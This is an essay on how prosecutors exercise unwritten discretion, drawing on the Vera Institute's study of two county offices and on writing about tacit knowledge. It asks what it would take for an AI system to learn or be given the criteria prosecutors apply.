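# Delegating unwritten discretion to AI systems: lessons from research on prosecutors

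## What does it mean for discretion to be unwritten?

Prosecutorial discretion is a prosecutor's authority to choose among lawful ways of handling a criminal case: whether to bring charges, which charges to bring, and whether to settle or go to trial. In the United States this authority is close to absolute. Gerard Lynch, in the encyclopedia article *Prosecution*, writes that courts almost never review charging decisions, and estimates that for probably over 90 percent of defendants the most important decisions are made in prosecutors' offices rather than courtrooms. Few of the criteria prosecutors apply in those decisions appear in any statute, and many are not written down at all. An office that wanted an AI system to make or recommend such decisions would first have to find out what the unwritten criteria are and whether anyone can state them.

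### One shoplifting case

In a hypothetical case, a 22-year-old with no criminal record walks out of a department store with a $90 jacket under her coat. A camera records the theft, a guard stops her at the door, and she admits it to the police officer who arrives.

The officer writes a report setting out the facts and the suspected offence, and refers the case to the local prosecutor. The officer has already used some discretion by referring the case instead of letting her go with a warning. In England and Wales, as Jasch described in *Police and Prosecutions* (2004), the police could close such a case themselves with a formal caution, and no prosecutor would hear of it.

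A line prosecutor (a staff lawyer who handles individual cases) reads the report and decides whether to bring charges and which ones. This is the charging decision, and a decision to bring no charges is a declination. If she does charge, she often has a choice of offences, because American criminal codes contain overlapping statutes with different penalties for the same act. Jeffrey Bellin's *Theories of Prosecution* discusses California's "wobblers", offences that a prosecutor may charge as a felony or as a misdemeanour, the lesser grade of crime, for the same conduct. For one jacket, the realistic options are probably a low-level theft charge or a milder one, such as trespass.

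The prosecutor may instead offer diversion, which means she pauses the case while the young woman meets conditions such as paying the store, attending a class and staying out of trouble for six months. If the woman meets them all, the case ends without a conviction. Some offices offer diversion before they file charges and others afterwards.

If the case goes ahead, the prosecutor will usually offer a plea bargain, in which the accused pleads guilty and the prosecutor reduces the charge or recommends a lighter sentence in return. A judge can reject the bargain, though Lynch reports that judges hardly ever do. A prosecutor can also dismiss a charge, which means dropping it after it has been filed. The guard may have moved to another city, or a second prosecutor may have taken over the file and decided that a jacket is not worth a trial.

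All these outcomes are lawful here, and so is full prosecution. The evidence is strong in every version of the story, so its strength cannot explain which outcome she gets.

### Why statutes leave the choice open

A theft statute defines conduct that courts may punish, but it does not usually require a prosecutor to seek punishment. This is partly because any general rule, as Schneider (1992) argues in *Discretion and Rules*, is bound to be incomplete or ambiguous and to work unfairly in some cases. Discretion reduces these problems, but it also weakens the rule and invites abuse.

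Lynch reports two defences of discretion. The practical defence is that American penal codes are full of overbroad and badly drafted offences, no budget would cover enforcing them all, and literal enforcement would be intolerable anyway. On this view, better drafting and more money would shrink the unwritten part. The principled defence is that the facts that bear on blame are too many and varied for any legislature to foresee, so something will stay unwritten however good the drafting. Shoplifting lends some support to both. A legislature could easily enact that first thefts under $100 lead to diversion, but that rule would not account for a first-time thief who steals to order for a resale ring, or a fourth-time thief who takes baby formula.

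Instead of a rule, American prosecutors have an instruction to see that justice is done, which the Supreme Court gave in *Berger v. United States* in 1935. Bellin considers the instruction empty because reformers cite justice to argue for leniency and their opponents cite it to argue for severity. Bellin argues that prosecutors should act as servants of the law and take the milder option whenever the legislature gives them a choice without guidance. The firm limits on prosecutors are narrow. A prosecutor may not select defendants by race, religion or political opinion, or bring a more serious charge to punish someone for appealing. Lynch considers both limits very hard to enforce. They apply only to charges that a prosecutor brings, so nobody can use them to force a prosecutor to bring a charge.

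Some countries instead make prosecution compulsory in principle. German prosecutors have a statutory duty to act on every prosecutable offence for which there are sufficient factual indications, and Article 112 of the Italian constitution also makes prosecution mandatory. Practice is less strict. Lonati and Panizza, in *The public prosecutor in the major contemporary legal systems*, introduce a comparison of 17 countries in which the line between compulsory and discretionary prosecution is blurring.

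The German exceptions are written into the code of criminal procedure. Section 153 allows a prosecutor to drop a less serious offence if the offender's guilt is minor and there is no public interest in prosecution. Section 153a allows the same if the offender makes a payment or meets some other condition. Prosecutors closed 577,586 cases under section 153 in 2024 and another 158,892 under section 153a, according to a government reply published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Justiz unter strukturellem Überlastungsdruck* (2026). The section 153 figure had risen by 43 percent in three years. About 30 percent of these closures came with a condition in Baden-Württemberg, compared with about 7 percent in Saarland. Differences in the mix of cases may explain some of that gap, but Jasch had already reported enormous variation in policy between German states, and even between court districts within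 one state.

The young woman with the jacket might therefore have fared much the same in Germany. In the early 2000s, Jasch reports, police in Saxony and Nuremberg invited adult shoplifters to pay a fixed sum, then sent the file to the prosecutor with a recommendation to drop the case. The prosecutor still decided, but was unlikely to refuse if the police had kept to the agreed criteria. The German duty does change the form of the decision, because a prosecutor who drops the case has to apply terms like "minor guilt" and "public interest" to it, while an American prosecutor doesn't have to apply any set terms.

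### Weak and strong discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong discretion fits this contrast, and Lynch applies it to prosecutors. In one weak sense, an official has discretion because the standard she must apply takes judgment. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to choose the five most experienced soldiers, people can argue about who is experienced, but a sergeant who chooses five recruits has made a mistake. In another weak sense, discretion means only that the decision is final. A baseball umpire has a defined strike zone and may misjudge it, yet nobody can overturn the call. An official has strong discretion when no standard binds her. In a version of the sergeant example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, the order is simply to pick five men, so the sergeant obeys it whichever five he picks.

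Lynch finds all of these senses of discretion in an American prosecutor's decision not to charge. The prosecutor judges, under an accepted standard, whether the evidence against the shoplifter would convince a jury. If she declines the case, no court can reverse her. She also decides whether the shoplifter's age, the store's wishes or the court's backlog should count at all, and for how much, which is discretion in the strong sense. Even strong discretion has limits. Lynch's example is a university registrar who must split a chemistry class into two sections. She may do it by alphabet or by lot, but not by race, and she has no authority over students who never signed up for chemistry.

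What it could mean for an AI system to get a case right depends on whether the discretion is weak or strong. A reviewer can argue that a decision made under weak discretion misapplied the governing standard, but the law provides no right answer for decisions made under strong discretion. The reviewer can still measure how often the system agrees with past prosecutors, though this doesn't show whether the prosecutors' choices were correct.

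Whose discretion is at stake also matters. In most American states, the elected chief prosecutor holds the strong discretion. A line prosecutor may work under an office norm, which is a shared expectation, not formal policy, about how to handle a kind of case. That norm can make her own discretion weak even though no law binds the office. An AI system in her position would have a standard to apply, if someone could identify it, but one that decided what the office's priorities should be would be doing the elected official's job.

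### Four situations behind one word

Suppose the file on the jacket ends with the word "Diverted" and gives no reason. At least four situations could explain that entry, and anyone who wants a machine to handle the next file would need to do something different in each.

Discretion may be unwritten because it rests on an unrecorded criterion, one that practitioners could state but have not written down. For example, everybody in a misdemeanour unit may know that a first theft goes to diversion if the store got its goods back undamaged, but nobody has needed to write that down. In such cases, it makes sense to ask practitioners for the rule and put it in the AI system's instructions. Training the system to infer the rule from ten thousand old files would be a waste when a supervisor could dictate it in a minute, and the system might infer it wrongly.

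Asking does take some skill. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studies how scientists pass on experimental know-how, describes a problem called mismatched salience in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), in which the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs to hear something and the newcomer does not know the right question. In Collins's account, the two sides resolve it by watching each other work. A supervisor explaining the diversion rule may well forget to say that the goods must be undamaged until someone shows her a file with a torn jacket.

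A concealed criterion is one that practitioners know but have reason not to disclose. An office may decline every theft under $100 and keep the figure quiet so that thieves do not steal just under the limit. A prosecutor may divert a case because she distrusts the arresting officer and does not want to say so in a file that defence lawyers could obtain. Her reason may also be less respectable, such as going easy on people from her own part of town. In all these cases, prosecutors may give an interviewer a cover story, and a system trained on the records could then reproduce the real criterion without anyone having approved or even noticed it. Before anyone gives an AI system a standard for such cases, somebody with authority has to learn of the criterion and decide whether to publish it, keep it confidential for a good reason, or abolish it.

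When a criterion is tacit, the prosecutor is willing to explain her decision but cannot fully put into words what she applies. She watches the video, reads the admission and concludes that this person will not reoffend. Asked why, she mentions the lack of a record, but the last three people she charged had no record either. If she reaches such conclusions consistently, and experienced colleagues reach the same ones from the same files, there is a pattern that a machine could learn. A written instruction will not capture all of it. Examples and corrections might capture more, and where they do not, the remaining option is deferral, in which the system hands the case to a person.

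The last possibility is noise, meaning variation between decisions on similar cases that no shared criterion explains. The prosecutor at the next desk would have charged the young woman, but her file went to whoever had room that morning. Each prosecutor may follow a consistent personal policy, so the variation need not seem random to either of them. Bellin counts over 25,000 attorneys in American prosecutors' offices and expects that, if they all follow their own ideas of justice, the same statute will be harsh in some counties and lax in others.

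More data does not remove noise, because the data contain no common standard for a system to learn. If 60 percent of similar files ended in diversion and 40 percent in a charge, depending only on which prosecutor opened them, a system that always gives the more common outcome will match the record at most 60 percent of the time. It will also turn a disagreement among prosecutors into a uniform rule that nobody adopted. Uniformity may be an improvement, but choosing the rule is a policy decision that someone should make knowingly.

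An outsider with only the files cannot tell these situations apart. Doing so requires asking prosecutors questions, some of them in confidence, and having several prosecutors review the same file independently. More than one situation can also apply to a single decision, as when an unrecorded rule about first offenders, a private doubt about the officer and a hunch about the suspect all support the same choice.

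### Knowing more than one can tell

People readily call a criterion tacit, or impossible to put into words, when nobody has yet tried hard to express it. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he observed that a person can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to tell how she keeps her balance or stays afloat. His later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Its example, which Thornton discusses in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how.

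Polanyi's explanation was that people who attend to a whole rely on its details without attending to them. He thought a detail has meaning only through its bearing on the whole, so turning one's full attention to it destroys that meaning. For the prosecutor, the whole would be something like "a frightened person who made one bad decision", and the details would be a pause on the video or the wording of the admission. If she turned her full attention to the pause, she would lose sight of what it suggested about the person.

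Thornton points out that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. Someone who cannot tell what she knows might be unable to tell all of it at once, or some of it might be impossible ever to put into words. Collins addresses this by dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, each harder to make explicit than the one before.

Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because someone is keeping it secret or no one has thought to mention it. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time. Unrecorded and concealed criteria are both relational, so Collins's "tacit" covers more than the tacit criterion in the shoplifting case. Collins adds that until someone spells it out, relational knowledge looks and feels just like the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge. That is a good reason to distrust a prosecutor's first statement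 that a decision was "just experience".

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Cycling is the standard example. In Polanyi's formula, the rider corrects a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this, but Collins notes that a fast enough robot might. This kind of knowledge can in principle be put into words, though probably by scientists studying the skill rather than by the people who have it. A prosecutor's quick reading of a face on video may be partly knowledge of this kind.

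Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it by living in that society. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be, because that depends on what people will accept. A prosecutor draws on the same sort of knowledge when she asks whether the public interest requires a conviction over one jacket, and the answer in her town may be different in five years. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some future science of the social might.

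So more effort could put the relational kind into words now and the somatic kind in principle, but not, on present understanding, the collective kind. Whether a machine could acquire a criterion is a separate question. Collins counts mechanisation as one way of making knowledge explicit. Thornton objects that building a typing machine leaves a skilled typist's knowledge of the keyboard as tacit as before, since the machine reproduces the task and not the typist's grasp of it. Thornton seems right, and the point also applies to prosecution. A model that predicted every diversion decision correctly would have mechanised the prosecutor's judgment, but the young woman and her lawyer would still have no statement of the criterion to read or dispute.

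### Three ways to give a machine a standard

An AI system can get a standard from written instructions, past decisions, or corrections to its output. Developers often combine these sources, but each provides different information about the standard.

Written instructions tell the system how to decide. The office might write, "Recommend diversion for a first theft under $100 if the store has recovered the goods." A language model can receive this instruction with each file, and a supervisor can change it in an afternoon. Anyone can read it and object to it. But it doesn't cover anything its author did not think to include. For example, it doesn't settle whether this counts as a first theft if the young woman completed a diversion programme at sixteen. The system will still produce an answer, but it will be based on something other than the instruction.

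In the simplest form of imitation learning, developers collect old files and their outcomes and adjust the system until its outputs match what prosecutors did. Nobody has to state the criteria, so the system can in principle learn tacit ones. It can also learn criteria that nobody would defend. Information that never reached the file, such as a phone call from the store manager, is unavailable to it. One of Collins's laboratory studies describes similar copying by physicists building an early type of gas laser. They copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. The lead turned out to be essential, but they would have copied a useless feature just as faithfully.

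Supervisors correct the system after it has made a recommendation. For example, it recommends charging the young woman, a supervisor changes that to diversion, and the developers use many such changes to adjust later recommendations. The supervisor only needs to recognise a departure from her standard, without having to state it in advance. People can often do this with criteria they cannot put into words.

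Collins's study of sapphire suggests how much this can add. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported measurements on sapphire crystals that no Western laboratory could repeat. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after one of the Russians had twice come to work beside them. The team's leader recalled that the visitor predicted a certain change would make things worse, and it did. But the team was learning from one acknowledged expert, and the apparatus showed within hours whether he was right. A prosecutor's office has many supervisors, and no comparable measurement shows whether diverting a shoplifter was the right decision. If one supervisor changes charges to diversions and another changes them back, the corrections contain the same noise as the old files.

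## What have researchers found inside prosecutors' offices?

An office can give an AI system its standard only if its prosecutors share one, and outsiders seldom get enough access to find out whether they do. The Vera Institute of Justice, a New York research organisation, got that access in 2010 and 2011 at two county offices it had worked with before. *The Anatomy of Discretion* (Frederick and Stemen, 2012) calls them Northern County and Southern County to keep them anonymous.

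Each county had a little under a million residents, but the offices differed. Northern County's office employed about 125 line prosecutors, who handled some 30,000 felony and 46,000 misdemeanour cases a year. Its district attorney (the elected chief prosecutor) was fairly new and favoured diversion. Southern County's office employed about 75 line prosecutors, who handled 13,500 felonies and a larger number of misdemeanours. Its district attorney had served for more than twenty years and ran a traditional office.

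### Four ways of studying a decision

Frederick and Stemen combined four methods. They analysed the offices' case records, which covered 76,721 cases in Northern County and 4,890 drug felonies in Southern County, and more than 1,100 paper files on Southern County felonies against people and property. Such records show what happened to a case but little about why.

They also ran a vignette study, in which many people decide the same invented cases. Each participant read ten short cases, with offenses ranging from failing to move on when told to, to assault with a pistol. The evidence was weak, middling or strong, and the researchers randomly assigned each defendant a race and a criminal record. The prosecutors rated the evidence, said whether they would accept each case, and chose charges and a plea offer. In Southern County, 62 prosecutors took part, a response rate of 92 percent. Only 21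 took part in Northern County, and the researchers left their answers out, so all the findings on invented cases come from one office.

Third, the researchers ran an opinion survey of 76 statements in the two offices and received 127 sets of answers. Finally, they held ten focus groups and seven interviews with people ranging from first-year prosecutors to the two district attorneys.

### "Can I prove the case?" and "Should I prove the case?"

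Prosecutors in both counties described their work as answering these two questions. "Can I prove the case?" requires predicting the outcome of a trial, and it matters most at screening, when a prosecutor first accepts or declines a case from the police. Southern County's district attorney said that if a prosecutor cannot prove the case, it does not matter how terrible the crime was. Two-thirds of survey respondents said the probability of conviction was the most important consideration at screening.

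The Southern County files broadly support this account. For crimes against people, the measures of evidence affected screening far more than all other factors combined, and for property crimes, about as much as those factors combined. In the invented cases, the prosecutor's own rating of the evidence was the only feature of a case with a statistically significant effect on whether she accepted it. This result is weaker than it looks, because a prosecutor inclined to take a case may also rate its evidence more highly.

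The question "Should I prove the case?" covers nearly everything else. Prosecutors mentioned the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and age, what a conviction would do to the defendant's life, whether the victim wanted to go on, and whether the defendant showed remorse or disrespect. New prosecutors in Southern County's misdemeanour court, who had little information and little time, relied on a feeling about the person. *An integrated model of prosecutor decision making*, which other researchers based on interviews and focus groups in three American jurisdictions, describes charging as "character construction", in which prosecutors form moral judgements about who defendants are, what motivates them and how far they are to blame.

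The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because predicting a trial's outcome means predicting how jurors will react, and jurors have moral views too. The manager of Northern County's drug unit said that most people regard all drug cases as minor, so prosecutors look for something else that will interest a jury, such as a long record or a gang connection. A criminal record then bears on both questions. *Prosecuting in the Shadow of the Jury* (2019) similarly reports that the mere possibility of a trial leads lawyers to reason from what an imagined public would accept. The Vera researchers watched one Northern County prosecutor screen a shooting in which the victim had a criminal record and open cases. She thought this would damage the victim's credibility and declined the case. Her decision was partly about evidence, but it also meant that the victim got less protection from the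 law because of their past.

Prosecutors' accounts of their own criteria did not always match the data. Prosecutors in focus groups said that a defendant's record could lead them to accept a weak case at screening or reject a strong one. Some statistical analyses found this effect at screening, but others found an effect only at later stages. In Northern County, cases with black or male victims were less likely to pass screening for crimes against people, property crimes and domestic violence, though no prosecutor gave race or sex as a reason. Some did say that victims with criminal records make difficult witnesses, which might explain part of the pattern, but this can't be checked because Northern County's records contain no measure of evidence.

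In a case like the stolen jacket, the first question is easy, so the decision depends on the second. *Legal Guilt, Normative Innocence, and the Equitable Decision Not to Prosecute* (Bowers, 2010) makes this point about petty crime in general and adds that prosecutors have no special claim to know the answer to the second question. If Bowers is right, prosecutors' agreement on such cases would show that they share a criterion but would be weak evidence that it is a good one.

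### Few policies, many norms

Neither office had written down much about how to answer either question. Southern County had a few office-wide rules. For example, prosecutors had to pursue drunk-driving cases above a certain blood-alcohol level and could not reduce a residential break-in to a misdemeanour. Northern County's prosecutors could name only one rule, which was to treat residential burglary as a violent crime and expect a prison sentence. A prosecutor there told Frederick and Stemen that "office policies are urban legends". In Southern County, each focus group listed different rules as the formal ones.

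Few prosecutors minded the lack of written rules. Several said that no rule book could cover all the cases they see, and more than three-quarters of survey respondents disagreed that criminal justice officials need more constraints on their discretion. Northern County's district attorney, who had deliberately avoided written policies, said that line prosecutors want complete discretion and complete guidance at the same time.

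The guidance came mostly from the units, which were teams of four to ten prosecutors. Many units specialised in one kind of crime, and both district attorneys left policy to the unit managers. New prosecutors in Southern County could recite several of the resulting norms: a defendant arrested on five or more charges had to plead guilty to the most serious one, nobody could earn a dismissal through community service, and nobody charged with possessing a gun could have the prosecution deferred. Prosecutors treated such norms as binding, and many of the norms fixed the outcome regardless of the strength of the evidence or the defendant's character. This counts against the view that cases are too varied for rules.

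Most of these are unrecorded criteria, which the researchers collected easily by asking prosecutors. But asking only one person or one focus group would have produced an incomplete list.

Norms also changed with the manager. One Southern County unit had a policy of accepting nearly every case the police brought and dropping the bad ones later, so it declined few cases and dismissed many. After a new manager told the unit to screen properly, declinations rose and dismissals fell. The prosecutors were mainly making the same judgement at an earlier stage, though someone who compared only their screening decisions before and after might conclude that they had become more lenient.

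### How newcomers learn

Southern County's units passed on their norms through "roundtables", regular meetings at which the whole unit discussed individual cases and often decided the charges or the plea offer. One manager said personal opinions tend to stand out at these meetings and colleagues then correct them. This resembles learning from corrections, except that the group makes them instead of a supervisor.

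The misdemeanour unit, which contained all the newest prosecutors, held no roundtables. Its manager reviewed decisions afterwards, and the office paired each newcomer with another newcomer in a single courtroom. "Everyone just seems to go with what your partner suggests", one of them said. Norms therefore developed between two people who were both guessing. Another new prosecutor hated drivers who pass stopped school buses and told such defendants to plead guilty to that offence or go to trial, knowing that colleagues would accept a lesser plea. This personal policy, though consistent, added noise across the office because the pleas available to these defendants depended on which prosecutor they got.

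Northern County had almost no roundtables and relied on peer pressure and conversation. It put new prosecutors into teams with experienced ones so that they would pick up the office's norms, but only 10 percent of its survey respondents thought new prosecutors got adequate training before handling cases alone, compared with 43 percent in Southern County.

The sociologist David Sudnow's *Normal Crimes* (1965), a study of a public defender's office in California, found that defence lawyers and prosecutors there had come to share a picture of the ordinary burglary or assault, including who commits it, how and where. When a case fitted the picture, both sides knew which lesser charge would settle it and needed little discussion. The lesser charge did not have to describe what had happened, because the lawyers were matching a penalty to a type of case. A man accused of molesting a child might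 plead guilty to loitering around a schoolyard even if he had been nowhere near one. A newcomer who tried to learn this practice from the penal code, or from the conviction records alone, would have badly misunderstood it.

Prosecutors also seem to change with time in the job. Ronald Wright and Kay Levine interviewed state prosecutors for *The Cure for Young Prosecutors' Syndrome* (2014), and the experienced ones recalled being more combative at the start, when every case seemed important, and more pragmatic later. Southern County's deputy district attorney said the hardest thing to teach newcomers was that they could not take every case to trial. These are recollections and impressions, though, and the people who would have stayed combative may have left the job. In Northern County's records, a prosecutor's years of experience mostly had no statistically significant effect on decisions,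 and the effects that did appear differed in direction between crimes. If prosecutors do mature, it may show more in their plea offers and manner than in which cases they accept.

### Agreement on paper, variation in practice

Prosecutors in both counties said they valued consistency. About 87 percent agreed that the same factors should influence decisions in similar cases. About 75 percent said it was important for outcomes to be similar within a unit, and 63 percent said the same about outcomes across units.

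The Vera study's central finding is that Southern County's prosecutors largely agreed about which invented cases to accept, but acceptance rates for real cases varied widely between the two offices, between units in the same office and between prosecutors in the same unit. The variation remained after Frederick and Stemen adjusted for the case features they could measure. In Northern County, differences between prosecutors' average acceptance rates accounted for roughly 10 percent of the variance in screening outcomes.

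Ten percent of the variance can mean large differences between prosecutors. Suppose an office accepts half of its cases. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with acceptance rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.25. A tenth of that is 0.025, and its square root, about 0.16, is the standard deviation of the prosecutors' acceptance rates. Prosecutors one standard deviation above and below the average would accept about 66 percent and 34 percent of cases. The choice of prosecutor could easily decide whether a borderline case is accepted.

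The figure may overstate noise because Northern County's electronic records did not include measures of evidence or criminal histories, so some prosecutors may have received weaker cases. It may also understate noise because it counts only differences between prosecutors' averages. Two prosecutors who each accept half of their cases add nothing to it, even if each would have accepted exactly the cases the other declined.

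Frederick and Stemen suggest that prosecutors' answers to the invented cases reflected what they considered ideal, while their decisions in real cases were responses to pressures that the invented cases left out. The researchers group these pressures as rules, resources and relationships.

Southern County had too few courtrooms. Its district attorney estimated that the county could hold about 450 trials a year, while the office handled about 10,000 felonies. Judges rotated between courtrooms and often postponed cases to avoid starting trials they could not finish. "To deal with this, you give away the farm", an experienced prosecutor said. The units held roundtables to rank their cases by evidence, seriousness, age and the victim's cooperation, then dismissed the lowest-ranked cases or offered those defendants better terms.

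Scarce resources explain lenient pleas and late dismissals well, but they explain less about screening, where the contrast between prosecutors lies. Southern County's deputy denied that the office ever refused a winnable felony for lack of resources, though Northern County's district attorney said scarce court time led the office to try harder to decline or defer cases early. But a shortage that affects everyone should make everyone stricter about which cases to take. It would produce differences only if prosecutors responded to it differently or if it affected some more than others.

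Relationships are a more likely explanation, since they differ from one prosecutor to the next. Northern County's prosecutors appeared before the same judge for about a year and knew, when they screened a case, which judge would hear it. Some managers told Frederick and Stemen that prosecutors adjusted their charges to suit the judge because they got tired of fighting. Eighty-six percent of survey respondents also said they at least occasionally felt pressure from police officers to accept cases, and even experienced prosecutors admitted to taking bad cases because of it. One Northern County prosecutor said that colleagues were less likely to charge a case if a "bad cop" was on it.

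A prosecutor who declines weak drug cases because her judge throws them out is applying a criterion, and a colleague in front of the same judge might well do the same. Her decisions would look random in a dataset that left out the judge's name. Prosecutors would have good reason to hide the criterion about bad officers from the police, whose cooperation they need.

Relationships may explain less than they seem to. In the survey, 88 percent of prosecutors said that the judge rarely or never affected which charges they filed, although focus group participants had described in some detail how it happened. Frederick and Stemen acknowledge that nobody measured how any of these pressures affected outcomes. The contrast may also be partly due to the test. Ten invented cases with tidy facts are easier to agree on than a real file with a missing witness statement, and the 10 percent figure comes from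 the county whose vignette answers the researchers did not use. Southern County prosecutors agreed on which invented cases to accept, but they differed significantly over charges, plea offers and whether to recommend incarceration. *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion* later examined this kind of disagreement with more than 500 prosecutors nationwide.

### What a recorded reason tells a reader

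Southern County's prosecutors recorded a reason when they dropped a charge, so its files offer some evidence about their criteria that does not depend on interviews. The table gives the percentage of charges dropped for each group of reasons, as Frederick and Stemen report them, and covers only charges with a recorded reason.

| Team and stage | Charges dropped | Evidence problems | Other charges pursued | Treated as misdemeanour | Other reasons |
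|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and property, screening | 760 | 70.7 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Person and property, before upper court | 289 | 33.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| Person and property, upper court | 860 | 21.5 | 62.3 | 1.4 | 14.8 |
| Drugs, screening | 1,171 | 96.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Drugs, district court | 532 | 18.4 | 44.5 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Drugs, grand jury stage | 964 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 0 | 38.9 |
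| Drugs, administrative court | 2,844 | 11.5 | 80.8 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Drugs, trial court | 224 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 0 | 11.5 |

The overall pattern fits the prosecutors' description of their work. Evidence matters most at screening, and most charges dropped later are part of a bargain. In the upper court, 47.3 percent of the person and property charges were dropped because the defendant had pleaded guilty to another charge in the same complaint.

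The individual reasons are less informative. At screening, the drug team gave "insufficient evidence for prosecution" for 87.5 percent of the charges it rejected. The phrase could cover an inconclusive laboratory test, an officer whom juries do not believe or a quantity too small for a jury to care about. At the grand jury stage, where prosecutors prepare to seek a formal indictment, the team marked 36.6 percent of dropped charges, about 350, as low priority "for unspecified reasons". In district court, another 33.1 percent carried the reason "no papering". *Misdemeanor Declination* (Natapoff, 2024) explains that this is a local name for declining a case, so the entry only restates the decision.

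Insufficient evidence is also the most common reason for declining cases elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that prosecutors in Ramsey County, Minnesota, declined 38.4 percent of the cases referred to them from 2018 to 2024 and gave this reason about 80 percent of the time. Police may well send prosecutors many weak cases. In both Vera counties, prosecutors complained that the largest police department had lost interest in investigating after an arrest. But "insufficient evidence" is also the easiest reason to give, because it invites little argument about values. When an officer pressed them to take a case, some prosecutors in the focus groups said they would argue that dropping it was more efficient, and others that the defendant did not deserve punishment. Experienced prosecutors seemed more comfortable discussing the case's legal problems. The reasons prosecutors enter on a form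 may likewise depend on the individual.

Southern County's reasons also cover only the charges that prosecutors dropped. Natapoff argues that a filed misdemeanour charge often doesn't mean that a prosecutor looked at the case and thought it worth pursuing. Prosecutors decline about 25 percent of felonies on average but often less than 5 percent of misdemeanours, and in many places they turn arrests into charges automatically. In Alaska in 2015, prosecutors dropped 3.7 percent of misdemeanours at or before the first court hearing, yet 30.6 percent were eventually dismissed. Natapoff concludes that the police in effect decide whom to charge. An entry reading "charged" for the young woman with the jacket might therefore reflect only the officer's view of her.

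### Law, or habit?

Marc Miller and Ronald Wright are more optimistic about recorded reasons. In *The Black Box* (2008), they studied the New Orleans office of Harry Connick, the district attorney from 1973 to 2002, who had his lawyers enter a reason into a database at each stage of a case. They also used summary data from Milwaukee, Charlotte and San Diego. They focused on declinations, or decisions not to prosecute, because no court reviews them and a prosecutor could most easily act on a whim when making them.

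Miller and Wright argue that prosecutors' reasons for declining to prosecute form patterns across many cases and types of crime. The patterns follow legal doctrine, the difficulty of proving particular offences, supervisors' priorities and what colleagues expect of a prosecutor in that office. Miller and Wright call this an internal legal order, and they say Herbert Wechsler was wrong to think it was missing. Wechsler, the main author of the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states used to rewrite their criminal law, complained in 1962 that prosecutors dispose of cases without reference to "any norms but those that they may create for themselves", and he thought that society had to that extent "abandoned law". Miller and Wright argue that a thoughtful chief prosecutor can use the internal legal order to achieve more consistency than judges or legislators ever have.

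They concede that a reader can learn little about the quality of any one decision from a standardised reason. The reasons may also follow a pattern that the decisions don't, because everyone in an office may know which reasons a supervisor will accept. A database of reasons for declining cases also leaves out other uses of a prosecutor's power, such as decisions about what evidence to disclose. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction that Connick's office had won, because the state had not disclosed witness statements that would have helped the defence.

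Wechsler and his critics disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Wechsler said that prosecutors make their own norms, which is roughly what Miller and Wright found. The dispute is over whether such norms should be called law. They guide behaviour, people in the office enforce them, and they comply with the statutes. But a defendant cannot look them up or ask a court to apply them, and in Southern County they could change with a new unit manager. Leider (2021), in *The Modern Common Law of Crime*, takes a position closer to Miller and Wright's, arguing that much of American criminal law consists of unwritten norms that people widely acknowledge and generally respect, much like the old common law.

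For someone who wants to delegate these decisions, the label matters less than whether the norms exist and are stable. Together, the New Orleans and Vera findings suggest that the norms exist, mostly at the unit level, and that they firmly settle some kinds of cases but leave others to individual prosecutors.

### Leniency by category

Murray (2025), in *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement*, argues that prosecutors have always declined to prosecute whole classes of offence, and that what they often say about judging each case on its own facts is a half-truth at best.

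Murray's oldest evidence of this kind is a 1930 survey by the political scientist Schuyler Wallace, who asked district attorneys across the United States whether they ever used their discretion to the point of nullifying archaic or unpopular laws. About 300 replied, and at least 90 percent said that this was common practice in their jurisdictions and that there were many laws they never enforced. Prosecutors widely declined to enforce Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and fornication, and parts of the traffic code. Many also mentioned the laws against alcohol and gambling, some property crimes, bans on concealed weapons, and civil rights laws.

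The people who answered the survey may have differed from those who did not, and Murray notes that Wallace may have paraphrased the question. Asking about "archaic or unpopular" laws also made it easier to say yes. Still, the answers are believable, because elected prosecutors had little to gain by admitting to the practice and Prohibition was failing at the time.

Murray defines categorical nonenforcement as a policy or practice that predictably favours leniency across many cases of a defined type. Leniency can mean no charge, diversion, or a misdemeanour charge in place of a felony. An unwritten practice of diverting first-time shoplifters would count. Murray claims that conventional prosecutors engage in categorical nonenforcement, but accepts that they also weigh individual circumstances in many situations. This matches what the Vera researchers heard in Southern County, where prosecutors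 praised flexibility and then listed their units' fixed rules.

In recent years some reform-minded district attorneys have openly announced that they won't prosecute certain offences, such as marijuana possession. Opponents have accused them of abandoning case-by-case judgement, and Texas and Georgia have passed laws against blanket non-prosecution. Murray replies that conventional offices also exempt categories of offence, but line prosecutors and middle managers set those categories informally and keep them quiet, while reformers tend to set them centrally and publish them. Murray also thinks the two kinds of leniency benefit different people, and that the older kind often favours those of higher standing. This part of the argument is more openly political, and Murray admits that sorting prosecutors into two camps is imprecise. But the historical examples include long periods in which prosecutors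 in some places did not prosecute lynching and domestic violence.

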